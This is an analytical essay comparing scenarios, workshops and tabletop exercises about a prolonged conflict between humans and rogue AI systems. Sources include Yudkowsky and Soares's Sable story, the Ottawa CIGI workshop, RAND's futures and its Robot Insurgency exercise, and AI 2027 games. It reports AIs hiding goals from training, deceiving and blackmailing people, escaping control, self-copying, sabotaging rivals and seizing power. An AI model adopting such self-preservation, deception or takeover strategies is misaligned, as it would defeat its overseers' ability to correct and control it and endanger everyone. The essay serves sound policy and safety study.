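*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a story about an AI called Sable. Its developer, Galvanic, has Sable work on hard mathematical problems overnight on a very large number of processors. That night, Sable works out that its aims differ from Galvanic's and that it must protect its own aims from further training. Companies later use copies of Sable for ordinary work, and the copies secretly cooperate.

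Sable escapes Galvanic's control and gets money and computing power of its own. It can't yet attack openly, because it has no robots to run power stations or make chips, and it isn't sure a more intelligent successor would share its aims. It recruits people one at a time by paying, deceiving or blackmailing them. Most don't know they are working for an AI, and those who suspect it don't know how many others there are.

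The turning point is an engineered disease that causes cancer in large numbers of people. Sable leaves most of humanity alive because it still needs workers. The survivors turn to AI for treatments and help with a severe labour shortage, and they build the robots and data centres that will replace them. Once Sable no longer depends on people and can safely make itself more intelligent, it uses up the Earth's resources and everyone dies.

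Sable depends on people for much of the story, but no war follows because people don't notice the threat and so don't organise against it. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident only of the ending and don't present the details as a prediction. They think a real superintelligence would find a route that people can't foresee. This position is consistent, but it means the story can't show how likely a hidden takeover is compared with one that people discover halfway.

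### Hidden groups and visible ones

How long the conflict lasts in these stories depends heavily on when people discover the AI side and how strong it is by then. Ånestrand noticed a similar pattern in older stories. In Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, an AI called Clippy escapes unnoticed, takes over a billion devices and eliminates humanity within a month. Governments try to lock down the internet, but the lockdown mainly stops the companies that obey it and causes a global recession. Some countries treat the lockdown as a Western act of war.

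Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* describes a scenario in which weak AI systems leak openly onto the internet. Countries respond by nationalising computing power and telecommunications, and people move their conversations to channels that verify their users as human. Superintelligence arrives much later because data and computing power are scarce. The leaked systems are never likely to win, but the defences against them change how states work, and strong states use AI to conquer failed neighbours.

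Early discovery doesn't always lead to a long conflict. In Gabriel Mukobi's *Scale Was All We Needed, At First*, Google DeepMind immediately announces that its AI has escaped. The AI attacks infrastructure, some people begin to worship it, and the story ends within days, with the AI making demands of the American president. A sustained conflict seems most likely when people discover AI groups early and the groups are still weak, as in Hammond's story and the first year of Ånestrand's.

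### How the dates compare with events

In Clymer's story, a superintelligence has arrived by June 2026 and an AI releases pathogens that month, but neither happened. Ånestrand's first figure is for November 2026, and events are well behind his schedule. By mid-June 2026, the website *Rogue AI Agent Tracker* (2026) had recorded no rogue agents that lasted in the wild, found new servers for themselves or traded freely with one another. The tracker could miss groups that hide well, although many of Ånestrand's early rogue AIs hide badly.

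His assumption that AI systems would find one another online has held up better. In *Import AI 472*, Jack Clark (2026) reports that agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's made about 18,000 posts on a German message board to communicate during a task. Agents can communicate this way without paying their own running costs or operating outside their developer's control.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has revised its forecast dates several times. It says that 2027 was its single most likely year when the scenario came out, while its median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025 it pushed back its median for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers by a year and a half. In early 2026 it graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about two thirds of the forecast speed. At that speed, the programming milestone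 of March 2027 would come in early 2028, and the crisis over Agent-4 in early 2029. But a ratio from a single year is thin evidence, and the project expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research.

A delay alone would not refute these stories. The AI Futures Project argues that its account of Agent-4 and the host states would unfold much the same way in 2030 or 2035, because it depends more on how fast AI improves near the human level than on when AI reaches that level. That pace matters even more for how long a conflict lasts. In Ånestrand's scenario, about 15 months pass between the first rogue AIs and Agent-4's escape. If every step took 50% longer, weak rogue AIs would have nearly two years to find hosts, customers and political supporters, and governments would have the same time to tighten controls on hardware.

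## Scenario sets from policy institutes

Policy institutes usually write several short scenarios so that officials can check whether a plan would work in more than one of them. Each scenario is a page or two long and has no full plot, and most of the parties are states and companies. A workshop in Ottawa produced one set in which an AI system is also an enemy in its own right.

### From thirty combinations to five scenarios

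The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) and the Privy Council Office, which advises Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held the workshop on 26 March 2025. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They received a background paper with the scenarios beforehand and discussed them for a day under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota published the scenarios and a summary of the discussion in 2026.

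The scenarios combine three uncertainties about AI in 2030:

- Capability can follow five paths. AI may stall near its present level, level off below AGI, keep improving fast without yet reaching AGI, accelerate to AGI, or grow exponentially to ASI.
- Controllability is either high or low, depending on whether users can reliably make AI systems do what they intend.
- The frontier may have many actors (for example, ten or more companies), two (such as one project each in the United States and China), or a single actor with an unassailable lead.

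Five paths, two levels of control and three options for the number of actors give 30 combinations. Cass-Beggs and da Mota kept those that raise new or neglected security problems, and favored fast progress. They treated the plateau and the fast path as nearly interchangeable, because people living through a plateau couldn't be sure it would last. They skipped the path that stops at AGI, since they expect ASI to follow almost immediately. For the slower paths, they kept only the controllable versions, because weaker systems seem easier to control and people adopt controllable systems more widely, which creates more opportunities for misuse.

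Five scenarios remained. In "AI Stall", AI progress stops but adoption continues. In "Precarious Precipice", AI is advanced but just short of AGI. In "Hypercompetition", humans control several artificial superintelligences (ASIs), which are run by five private companies in one version and by the American and Chinese governments in another. In "Hyperpower", humans control a single ASI. In "Rogue ASI", nobody controls the ASI.

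These choices remove most of the cases in which a long conflict with AI systems seems likely. AI is uncontrollable in 15 of the 30 combinations. The "Rogue ASI" scenario covers the three that involve superintelligence, and no scenario covers the other twelve. In those twelve, people lose control of systems at or below human level, which might survive for years without being able to win.

"Precarious Precipice" comes closest to a scenario of lasting conflict. In it, AI agents complete tasks that take human experts hours or days, and millions of humanoid robots work in factories and specialised operations. Bottlenecks keep AI below AGI, at least for a while. People can control most systems, but some agents with unpredictable goals might escape control. Workshop participants added that autonomous agents might collude, which they saw as both a new form of attack and a possible loss of control.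 If some agents did escape, the same bottlenecks would stop them from becoming superintelligent. A conflict with them could then last as long as the bottlenecks do, which makes this scenario a better starting point for a long conflict than "Rogue ASI". Cass-Beggs and da Mota don't develop it that way.

Later Canadian debate has continued to link loss of control to superintelligence. A policy paper from the Network for Strategic Analysis (2026), a Canadian research network, cites the workshop as a reason to prepare now. It argues that, of the four kinds of risk it discusses from advanced AI, all but loss of control could arise before AI surpasses human intelligence. A permanent, worldwide loss of control may indeed require AI that capable. The claim is less convincing for a limited loss of control, because the agents in Ånestrand's story of rogue replication escape human control long before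 they are superintelligent. A government that accepted the paper's view might plan only for an unbeatable opponent and be unprepared for weaker AI systems that it can't get rid of.

### How the rogue ASI uses people

The rogue ASI scenario begins with a race between companies. Some build systems that are safe by design or keep them in closed environments, but less careful competitors overtake them. One or more superintelligent systems then emerge with goals of their own. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it possible but very unlikely that such a system would by chance have the goal of respecting human interests.

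At first the ASI can't act in the physical world without help. It recruits people through employment, threats or persuasion, and they help it build its own means of perceiving and acting. It also pretends to share human goals. It may develop medicines and energy technologies, advise one or more powerful states, and design weapons with which its human allies can defeat their enemies. Meanwhile, it secretly sabotages any technology that could threaten its position.

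One of the ASI's first priorities is to prevent anyone from building a rival. It may persuade people that a rival is bound to be dangerous and that they must shut it down, or it may attack the rival project with cyberweapons. If both methods fail, it may negotiate an agreement with the rival.

The dependence ends once the ASI has robot factories that can build more robot factories. It then decides that humanity is an obstacle, picks the best moment, and destroys or disempowers everyone, including its former allies. Cass-Beggs and da Mota mention bioweapons and drone swarms, but think the ASI might use a method that people can't imagine. They also say that several rogue ASIs might fight one another, but think this is unlikely to put humans back in control.

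The ASI and its human allies form a mixed community, though the allies may not know what they have joined. The first open fighting could easily be between two groups of humans, one of them armed by the ASI. The other group would have good reason to expose the ASI, but its allies would be winning the war with its help, and an accusation that their best adviser was secretly hostile would look to them like enemy propaganda. Their refusal to listen could prolong the human war, which would benefit the ASI.

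Cass-Beggs and da Mota don't say how long the ASI needs people. Suppose it needed 100 million robots to run mines, power stations and chip factories, and started with 1 million. The ASI would depend on people for between six and seven years if the number of robots doubled every year, or just over 13 months if it doubled every two months. Intelligence would shorten the doubling time, but the first factories would still need steel, motors and electricity from an economy that people run.

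During this time, human workers could stop the expansion if they understood what they were building. In the scenario, the ASI prevents this through an almost perfect ability to deceive and persuade. Cass-Beggs and da Mota write that it is "most likely too late to stop it" once the system can outthink humanity. That is plausible for a single contest of planning, but less obvious for a project that takes years and needs millions of workers, any of whom might notice something.

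The two authors' recommendations suggest that they expect a longer struggle than their narrative describes. They advise governments to prepare to isolate or destroy the data centre where a rogue ASI emerges and, if it escapes, to shut down the internet and all computing equipment it may have reached. They also want civilisation to be able to continue through a prolonged shutdown of most computing facilities. If computers stayed off for months, people would be in a stalemate with the hidden copies of the ASI, which the narrative does not allow for.

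### Would coexistence be unstable?

In a footnote, Cass-Beggs and da Mota call a mixture of controlled and rogue ASIs unstable, without giving an argument there. The reasons for this assumption matter because if such a mixture didn't last long, a human coalition with its own ASI couldn't have a long conflict with a rogue ASI.

"Hypercompetition", in the same work, provides some support. In it, a rogue ASI might be able to overpower a controlled one because it faces fewer constraints. A controlled ASI has to protect the people it serves and may have to wait for their permission. One of humans' first priorities is therefore to use their ASIs to prevent rogue ones. Each side would have strong reasons to act before the other grew stronger, which is the commitment problem in Fearon's work on war.

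*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) argues that once AI has automated the main bottlenecks of AI research, the best AI will also produce the fastest improvements, so the leader's advantage can only grow. The paper applies this argument to competing states, but the same reasoning would apply to a human coalition and a rogue ASI.

The reasoning doesn't show that the conflict would be short. If the two sides start equal, and one doubles its capability every five months and the other every six, the leader is twice as capable after 30 months and ten times as capable after a little over eight years. The lead grows the whole time, as Amadori and colleagues expect, but a war could go on for years before the lead became decisive. The lead might also stop growing if both sides ran short of chips or power, or if the weaker side kept stealing the stronger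 side's models. Cass-Beggs and da Mota give theft as one reason several actors could reach ASI at the same time.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota's treatment of two human-controlled ASIs makes the footnote harder to defend. In that scenario, neither power can confidently defeat the other without risking serious damage to itself, even if their capabilities are only roughly equal. They conclude that a "stable duopoly" is possible, especially if the ASIs give their governments accurate advice about the benefits of peace. They expect the greatest danger before the balance settles. If two ASIs under human control can deter each other, it isn't clear why a controlled and a rogue ASI of similar strength could not.

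The two cases differ because Goldstein's point that AI systems might have no cities or civilians applies to a rogue ASI. The ASI might therefore deter humans more than they could deter it. The balance would be more even if it had invested heavily in factories and data centres, which are large, fixed and easy to bomb. It would have to build them to grow, so growth would make it easier to deter.

The two sides could also reach a settlement, which the footnote leaves out. The rogue ASI in the scenario is willing to negotiate with a rival ASI, and the narrative doesn't require the rival to be rogue too. In the AI Futures Project's story about Agent-4 and its host states, misaligned systems make this kind of deal with a largely trustworthy one. Rivals can also work on stability deliberately. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND,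 Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) discuss a global security architecture that would keep competing actors stable enough for longer-term cooperation. Including a rogue ASI would be much harder, because inspectors would have to verify what it was thinking or building.

The assumption is a weak reason to leave out the years before one side wins, though it may well hold over decades. The 30 combinations also obscure those years, because each gives controllability a single value for the whole world. If controllability could be high, low or mixed, there would be 45 combinations, 15 of them with both controlled and uncontrolled systems.

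### What the participants would have done

The workshop participants who discussed the rogue ASI agreed with much of the scenario. They expected events to move faster than governments could make decisions, and they feared human extinction or enslavement. Many thought that even extensive planning might fail because people might be unable to imagine what an ASI would do. Their proposals nevertheless assume a conflict in which humans survive for some time.

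Some suggested asking the ASI what it wanted, or negotiating with it. Negotiation would work only if humans had something to offer or withhold. Early in the scenario they have their labour, their factories and their electricity, but after the ASI builds its own factories, they have only threats. Negotiation therefore makes most sense while the ASI is pretending to be friendly, but people are least aware then that they need to negotiate.

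Several participants proposed specialised training, citizen defence brigades and backup systems that work without computers. They took these ideas from Cold War plans for the aftermath of a nuclear war. Local brigades could guard power stations and food stores, pass messages without the internet, and arrest people who help the ASI. They would be of little use against an ASI that could kill everyone at once, but they could matter against one that still depended on human helpers. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also list brigades and stockpiles among their responses to a rogue ASI, although the brigades play no part in their narrative.

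The group also considered more drastic measures, including a worldwide attack with electromagnetic pulses (bursts of energy that destroy electronics) and a popular uprising against machines. Participants admitted that either could cause mass starvation and the loss of much human knowledge.

In the closing session, several participants questioned whether an ASI would be superior in every respect, which is the clearest disagreement with the narrative. They wanted to look for "elements that are not its strength" and attack those. Gruetzemacher's list of the infrastructure an advanced AI system needs suggests some possible targets, such as power supplies and chip production. Humans might hold back an ASI for years if it were good at persuasion and science but short of machines, unless it could quickly turn a strength in one area into strength in all the others, as it does in the narrative.

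One contributor observed that the riskiest scenarios were those with ASI in the fewest hands. Spreading ASI more widely would give a human coalition more systems to use if one went rogue, but it would also create more places from which a rogue ASI could emerge. The organisers recommend preventing anyone from developing AGI or ASI until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. Both views are reasonable, but the first leads to a coalition in which many members own powerful AI systems, and the second to one whose members jointly make sure that no one does.

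The published summary shows that some participants with experience of security work, when asked to imagine a superintelligent enemy, thought about prolonged resistance and talks as well as prevention. These ideas aren't forecasts. The organisers gave participants the scenarios, the day covered seven versions of the future, and the summary doesn't show how many people supported each proposal.

### RAND's eight futures

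In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) examine how AGI would change the balance of power between states. They define AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can. They reviewed earlier work, drafted scenarios and revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. They chose scenarios for the size of their effects rather than their likelihood.

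Pavel and colleagues sort eight futures by how many actors are close to AGI and by who gains or loses power, and they state the assumptions behind each one. Their method draws on assumption-based planning, a RAND technique in which planners write down a plan's assumptions and watch for signs that they are no longer true.

| | United States gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose | AGI development stops |
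|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors race closely** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One actor leads** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

#### The AGI Coup

In the AGI Coup scenario, a single developer leads and both the United States and its adversaries lose power. The title suggests that the AGI gains the power they lose. This could happen if one project gets far ahead of the others and people fail to control what it builds.

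Pavel and colleagues discuss control most directly in their scenario of a coalition of democracies, which they say many policymakers and technologists hope for. The coalition works only if developers can make AGI reliable and keep its behaviour in line with human priorities. They treat this as a technical assumption that does not depend on markets or geopolitics, so a country could develop AGI first, keep its allies and still lose control of its own system.

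Centralisation also affects how long humans could resist. If one project were far ahead, humans would have no comparable AI system as an ally, so an AGI coup would be more likely to be quick than if several projects had similar capabilities.

Pavel and colleagues expect export controls on advanced chips to influence how many actors can build AGI. The controls could keep powerful systems away from terrorists and hostile states, but they could also help give one project the lead that the AGI Coup scenario depends on. A government worried about rogue AI therefore has to weigh the danger of many weakly supervised projects against the danger of one project that nobody could check or resist.

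#### The Corked Bottle

In the Corked Bottle, several actors racing towards AGI all stop because they share a belief that the technology is too dangerous to finish. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), a newsletter about the report, describes the trigger as a large-scale AI malfunction. Pavel and colleagues define the outcome as one in which AGI never arrives and so has no effect on geopolitics. They present the scenario as one example of how development could stop.

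This conflict scenario ends with humans containing AI. But stopping development doesn't delete the systems that already exist. Pavel and colleagues note that a model is mostly software, which is easy to copy and download, so models are likely to spread if their owners want them to. They also point out that the United States doesn't control the whole chip supply chain and needs its allies' help to deny chips to anyone else. A halt would need at least as much cooperation, including from adversaries.

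A natural extension of RAND's future would have the malfunctioning system leave copies of itself on servers around the world. The halt would deny those copies the computing power they needed to improve, but it would also stop the human coalition from building a stronger AI to hunt them. Both sides would stay near their existing strength, and the coalition would have to search for servers while making sure that none of its own members secretly resumed development. A successful halt could easily produce a long conflict at a low level of violence. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a later RAND exercise on a related situation, Robot Insurgency, which centres on American officials' choices when rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack.

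#### Wars over AGI

In Mushroom Cloud Computing, the other future in which development stops, one actor leads but a war prevents it from reaching AGI. The Ottawa participants had a similar fear about an American monopoly on ASI. Several named nuclear confrontation as the main risk, and one thought an adversary might start it to limit American dominance before the gap became too large. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also report worries about a military coup inside the country that controls the ASI.

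All of these are conflicts among humans over who will own AI. They matter for a conflict with AI systems because they would weaken the human coalition before it formed. States that had recently attacked one another's data centres would find it hard to share information about a rogue AI, and some might prefer to hide one that was damaging an enemy.

The main limitation of RAND's set for this subject is that it records only whether the United States and its adversaries gain or lose power. An AI group could therefore have a large effect that the table doesn't show, for instance by fighting for one adversary or by weakening every state slightly. The two futures in which both sides lose come closest to showing other winners. In the Wild Frontier, where many actors have AGI, these could be companies or armed groups. Pavel and colleagues warn that decentralised development could destabilise the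 world if such non-state actors became much more powerful. Weak states and many armed groups would give rogue AI systems plenty of possible hosts, so the Wild Frontier has at least as much potential for a long conflict as the AGI Coup.

### Other scenario sets

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. From August 2024 to April 2025, the team combined expert consultation with morphological analysis, in which researchers list the possible values of each factor and look for combinations that fit together. They started with 25 factors. Even two values per factor would give more than 33 million combinations, so the team's judgement about which ones to develop matters far more than in the Ottawa set.

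The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* lists loss of control among its key messages. It warns that human feedback and other current oversight methods may fail as models become more capable, and that commercial and geopolitical pressure makes this worse by rewarding shortcuts. This describes how people could lose control, but not an AI group with aims, resources or human allies. A scenario of sustained conflict would also need to specify what the uncontrolled systems want and what they need from people. Another key message is that many people underestimate how strongly societies may resist the changes AI brings. People who resist could join a human coalition, although those angry about losing their jobs might target employers and governments instead of AI systems.

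The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), which Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite as another example of a scenario study, covers the course of AI development to the end of the decade. A trajectory describes what AI systems can do at each date. A scenario in which those systems are party to a conflict needs a further assumption about whose instructions they follow, because the same capability could belong to a company's workforce, a state's cyberweapon or a rogue group, and each would produce a very different war.

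Governments also write scenario sets. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science), combines six critical uncertainties into five narratives. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) uses four scenarios to help officials question their assumptions. Both are planning tools, and an official preparing for a long conflict could add a group of AI systems to one of the scenarios without changing much else.

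The choice of dates would still be a problem. The Ottawa scenarios all describe the world in 2030, and RAND's describe long-run outcomes. Such scenarios can show that a conflict is under way or who won it. To plan for a ten-year conflict, officials would need descriptions of the same future at two or more dates, and an account of how each side replaced its losses in between.

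## Tabletop exercises with officials and experts

Unlike readers of a written scenario, officials in a tabletop exercise have to decide together what to do, in limited time and before they know how the crisis will develop. RAND's Robot Insurgency deals most directly with AI systems as an enemy. Other exercises focus on competition between states and companies, which affects whether a human coalition could form and stay together.

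### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and published the results that October. Each run had different players, lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players played members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on security. A facilitator chaired the meeting as National Security Advisor. After a briefing, the players discussed options that their imaginary staffs had drawn up, then recommended a course of action to the president.

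The four groups had 14, 13, 12 and 11 players. Of the 50, 17 were current or former government principals or staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations. The fourth group had only government participants, while the third had just one. Because the groups differed so much, a point raised in all four runs is less likely to reflect who was playing than a point raised in only one or two.

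In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power control systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is behind it. The options include military action against suspected states and a shutdown of digital systems.

The second turn takes place a week later, after investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through networks worldwide and have started taking control of factories. They don't communicate with anyone, and their motives are unknown. They have no human members or supporters in the scenario, so they are in effect an AI-only community.

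RAND set these events in late 2025 or early 2026. Nothing on that scale happened then, although AI agents have since carried out smaller real attacks.

### The attribution problem

In the first turn, what the players wanted to do depended mostly on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
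| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Rogue AI agents | Lock down networks quickly, before the agents spread further | Necessary partner |

These responses are incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it to help lock down the world's networks. Players in every run therefore wanted the government to get better at tracing AI-enabled attacks quickly. Smith and colleagues report that players also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

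For the United States, blaming China for a rogue AI's attack would probably be worse than blaming a rogue AI for a Chinese attack. The first mistake could start a war with the partner the United States most needed. The second would lose time and might lead it to share intelligence with its attacker. Suppose the first mistake does 10 units of harm and the second does 4, and China and a rogue AI are the only suspects. Mobilising against China is then the better choice only if the president is more than about 71% sure that China was responsible.

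An AI side could exploit this uncertainty by leaving evidence that points to a rival state. Robot Insurgency doesn't test this because the second briefing gives the players the right answer after a week. In a real crisis, the answer could take months or remain in dispute.

Knowing that AI agents carried out an attack would also leave open who was behind them and whether the attack was deliberate. In Ånestrand's story of rogue replication, states release rogue AIs because their origin is hard to trace. The players also wanted ways to identify the agents' origin or owner and to find out whether an attack was an accident. If a mixed community of a state, a criminal group and some AI systems were responsible, members of the human coalition could honestly disagree about who the enemy was, and this could easily prolong a conflict.

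### Shutting down machines and networks

All four groups wanted to shut down machines that the attacker might control and to cut critical infrastructure off from the attack. They didn't know which machines were most at risk, or whether the government could organise a shutdown. Without a better guide, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. Private companies build and run most of these systems, and many of the robots may come from abroad, so the government would need help from firms in several countries at short notice. Some players suggested physical off-switches inside the machines. In two runs, players raised concerns about security and civil rights.

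In the second turn, every group wanted to counterattack but was unsure how. Suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Players also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so people would need some other way to coordinate. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. They also said the United States had no plan for this kind of crisis and no means to carry one out.

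A month later, Michael Vermeer, a co-author of the Robot Insurgency report, compared three of the most drastic responses in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). The United States could in theory carry out any of them alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

| Option | Intended effect | Cost to humans | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions at high altitude | Damage the electronics that the AI runs on | Massive damage to infrastructure and the economy, and a risk of nuclear retaliation | Shielding varies so much that nobody can predict the effect |
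| Global internet shutdown | Stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating | Loss of essential services and severe economic harm | The internet has too many alternative routes to shut down completely |
| Specialised AI tools that compete with the rogue AI for computing power, or find and delete it | Weaken or remove the AI on each system it has reached | Less physical damage, but the tools might escape control themselves | The tools don't exist yet and might lose to a sophisticated opponent |

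He considers the AI tools more likely to work than the other options, though still highly speculative. A government might combine the options by using the AI tools first, then restricting the internet to stop the AI from spreading again, and keeping electromagnetic pulses as a last resort. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that countries need to plan together before a crisis, and that the lack of good remedies makes prevention more important.

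This is a strong argument against relying on last-minute unilateral action, but it doesn't show that every response would fail. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI, though he says these are probably critical to any overall strategy. He also assumes an AI that can survive without human maintainers. An AI side that still needed people to repair its servers would be more vulnerable to local measures and to a strike by its workers.

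A shutdown also limits how long people can keep fighting. If searchers cleared 5% of the remaining infected systems each day, and society could manage for 30 days without the internet, about a fifth of the originally infected systems would still be infected when connections came back, and the agents could spread again. People would then have to choose between another shutdown and living with the agents.

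One exercise that followed the AI 2027 scenario played out a version of this choice. According to a participant's published account, the players in Washington included well-known AI thinkers and current or former government officials. When the AI openly went rogue, the players shut it down internationally, going as far as unplugging all the servers, which took a few months. By then, a very intelligent AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end of the game, most of the players agreed that they had lost, because the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and regain power.

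The shutdown had also removed every AI system that might have been able to compete with the hidden one. The same dilemma arose in all four runs of Robot Insurgency, where at least some players in each group thought that defence against AI-enabled attacks would require AI and wanted its development to continue. A human coalition therefore has to decide early which of its own AI systems it trusts enough to leave running. If it shuts them all down, it may have only human investigators and ordinary software to search for a superhuman opponent.

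However, the players in Washington stopped before playing out the defeat they predicted. At that point the AI was in hiding and the humans controlled the hardware, a situation that could begin a long conflict. Their prediction may be right, but it is based on what they already believed about superintelligence.

### Would the human coalition hold together?

After learning that the attackers were AI agents, all the Robot Insurgency groups considered cooperation with China vital. They wanted to set up a private channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI in advance, because it would be hard to do so in time once a crisis began. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the United States during the attack. Nobody in the exercise represented China, so it couldn't test whether China would agree to cooperate and also be deterred.

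In Intelligence Rising, players take the parts of the United States, China and AI developers such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes lessons from 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. An expert in eliciting judgements questioned the three senior facilitators about what they had seen.

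The facilitators recall that companies usually race one another and often neglect safety internally while emphasising it to governments. American companies tend to side with the United States and Chinese ones with China. The bloc that is losing the race often uses military force to stop the other from deploying its AI, as Fearon's commitment problem predicts for a side that expects to become weaker. Players sometimes agree to slow down, but they find it hard to trust one another, and deception is common. Theft of AI models or research secrets is among the most frequent events.

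Wars and thefts like these would make it harder for states to cooperate against a rogue AI later. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to believe that a successful agreement would have to protect the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. A similar guarantee might help a coalition against AI systems, because its weaker members would otherwise fear what the strongest would do after a victory.

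Still, the game is weak evidence that states would race, because its designers built it to resemble a race and one of its two purposes is to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI. It is better evidence of what tends to go wrong once a race has begun, but that evidence also depends on the rules and on the memories of facilitators who knew what the game was meant to teach.

Another player's account compares two exercises by the AI Futures Project. In the first, a competent American government that took the danger seriously led an international pause in AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, China took this role while the United States and its companies behaved much as most people would expect, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and international influence, so it had little to offer a leading rival that wouldn't negotiate. The contrast suggests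 that which state tries to lead the coalition matters a great deal. But each game was played only once, and the second started about nine months before superintelligence. Kokotajlo thought a bolder China might have done better.

Allies may also hesitate to share what they know. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members responding to criminals who used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials debated whether to share information about the threat only with trusted allies or more broadly, including with possible adversaries. They also disagreed about whether the situation was a national crisis, and concluded that governments should agree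 beforehand on thresholds for what counts as one.

These exercises treat AI as a tool of criminals, but their second turn is also relevant to rogue AI. In that turn, an equally capable competing model appears with few safety restrictions and files that anyone can download, so the government can no longer solve the problem by pressuring one developer. METR's analysis of rogue replication begins with a similar loss of control over a model's files, after which no government could order every copy returned.

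Divisions inside a country could be just as damaging. RAND ran its Societal Warfare scenario seven times between June 2025 and April 2026. In it, a Chinese campaign exploits Americans' anger about AI safety and lost jobs, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Smith and colleagues report that players thought the campaign succeeded, despite unconvincing messages, because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign influence quickly enough to respond. A rogue AI that claimed to be a victim of its developer, as Agent-4 does when it writes to foreign leaders, could appeal to the same distrust.

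According to an Axios report, reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms are privately working through scenarios of a political revolt after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. They expect Democrats in Congress to try to shut down AI quickly and to run into difficulties, partly because people can already download many capable models freely. OpenAI said that it runs exercises to prepare for a range of circumstances and doesn't treat any of them as inevitable. If the report is accurate, the companies are preparing mainly for a dispute with their own government, which would need their help against rogue AI agents.

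Two of the Robot Insurgency groups discussed whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves. Some players were in favour, and some participants in the Ottawa workshop similarly proposed citizen brigades. Other players feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed. The groups also talked about public panic, but Smith and colleagues do not mention any discussion of citizens who might side with the agents.

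### Who plays the AI?

An exercise about conflict with AI needs some way to decide what the AI does. In Robot Insurgency, the agents follow a script and never communicate, so the players can't negotiate with them. The players wanted a psychological analysis of the agents' intentions and a way to talk to them. Without negotiation, the exercise can't show whether the two sides could have reached a settlement, which is the main question in the formal models of war.

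In the AI 2027 exercises, a person plays the AI. Adler, in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, describes taking that role in a group of about a dozen. Other participants played the US president and his chief of staff, and one man represented everyone who works on AI safety. Each round lasted 30 minutes and covered a few months, during which the AI grew more capable. Dice determined the AI's initial values. It wasn't evil, but it had to put its own survival first if that conflicted with doing right by humanity.

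Random values are sensible because they stop the organisers from choosing an enemy that suits their expectations. But somebody still has to decide which values are possible and how likely each one is. As Adler points out, a human player can't plan as well as a superintelligence. Players could therefore make the AI side too weak, or too strong if the facilitator assumed that any attempt at persuasion by a superhuman AI would work. The player who compared the two AI Futures Project exercises thought that AIs could effectively take over by persuasion early in a game, but was unsure whether real systems would be so persuasive.

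That player also reported that AIs with different instructions often came into conflict rather than acting as one bloc. But the five largest AI groups held about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people, so the exercise could treat the AI side as a few large factions and many minor ones. A reader of the account objected that identical models with different instructions could have thousands or millions of separate goals. If the reader is right, an exercise with one AI player leaves out most of the rivalries that a human coalition might exploit.

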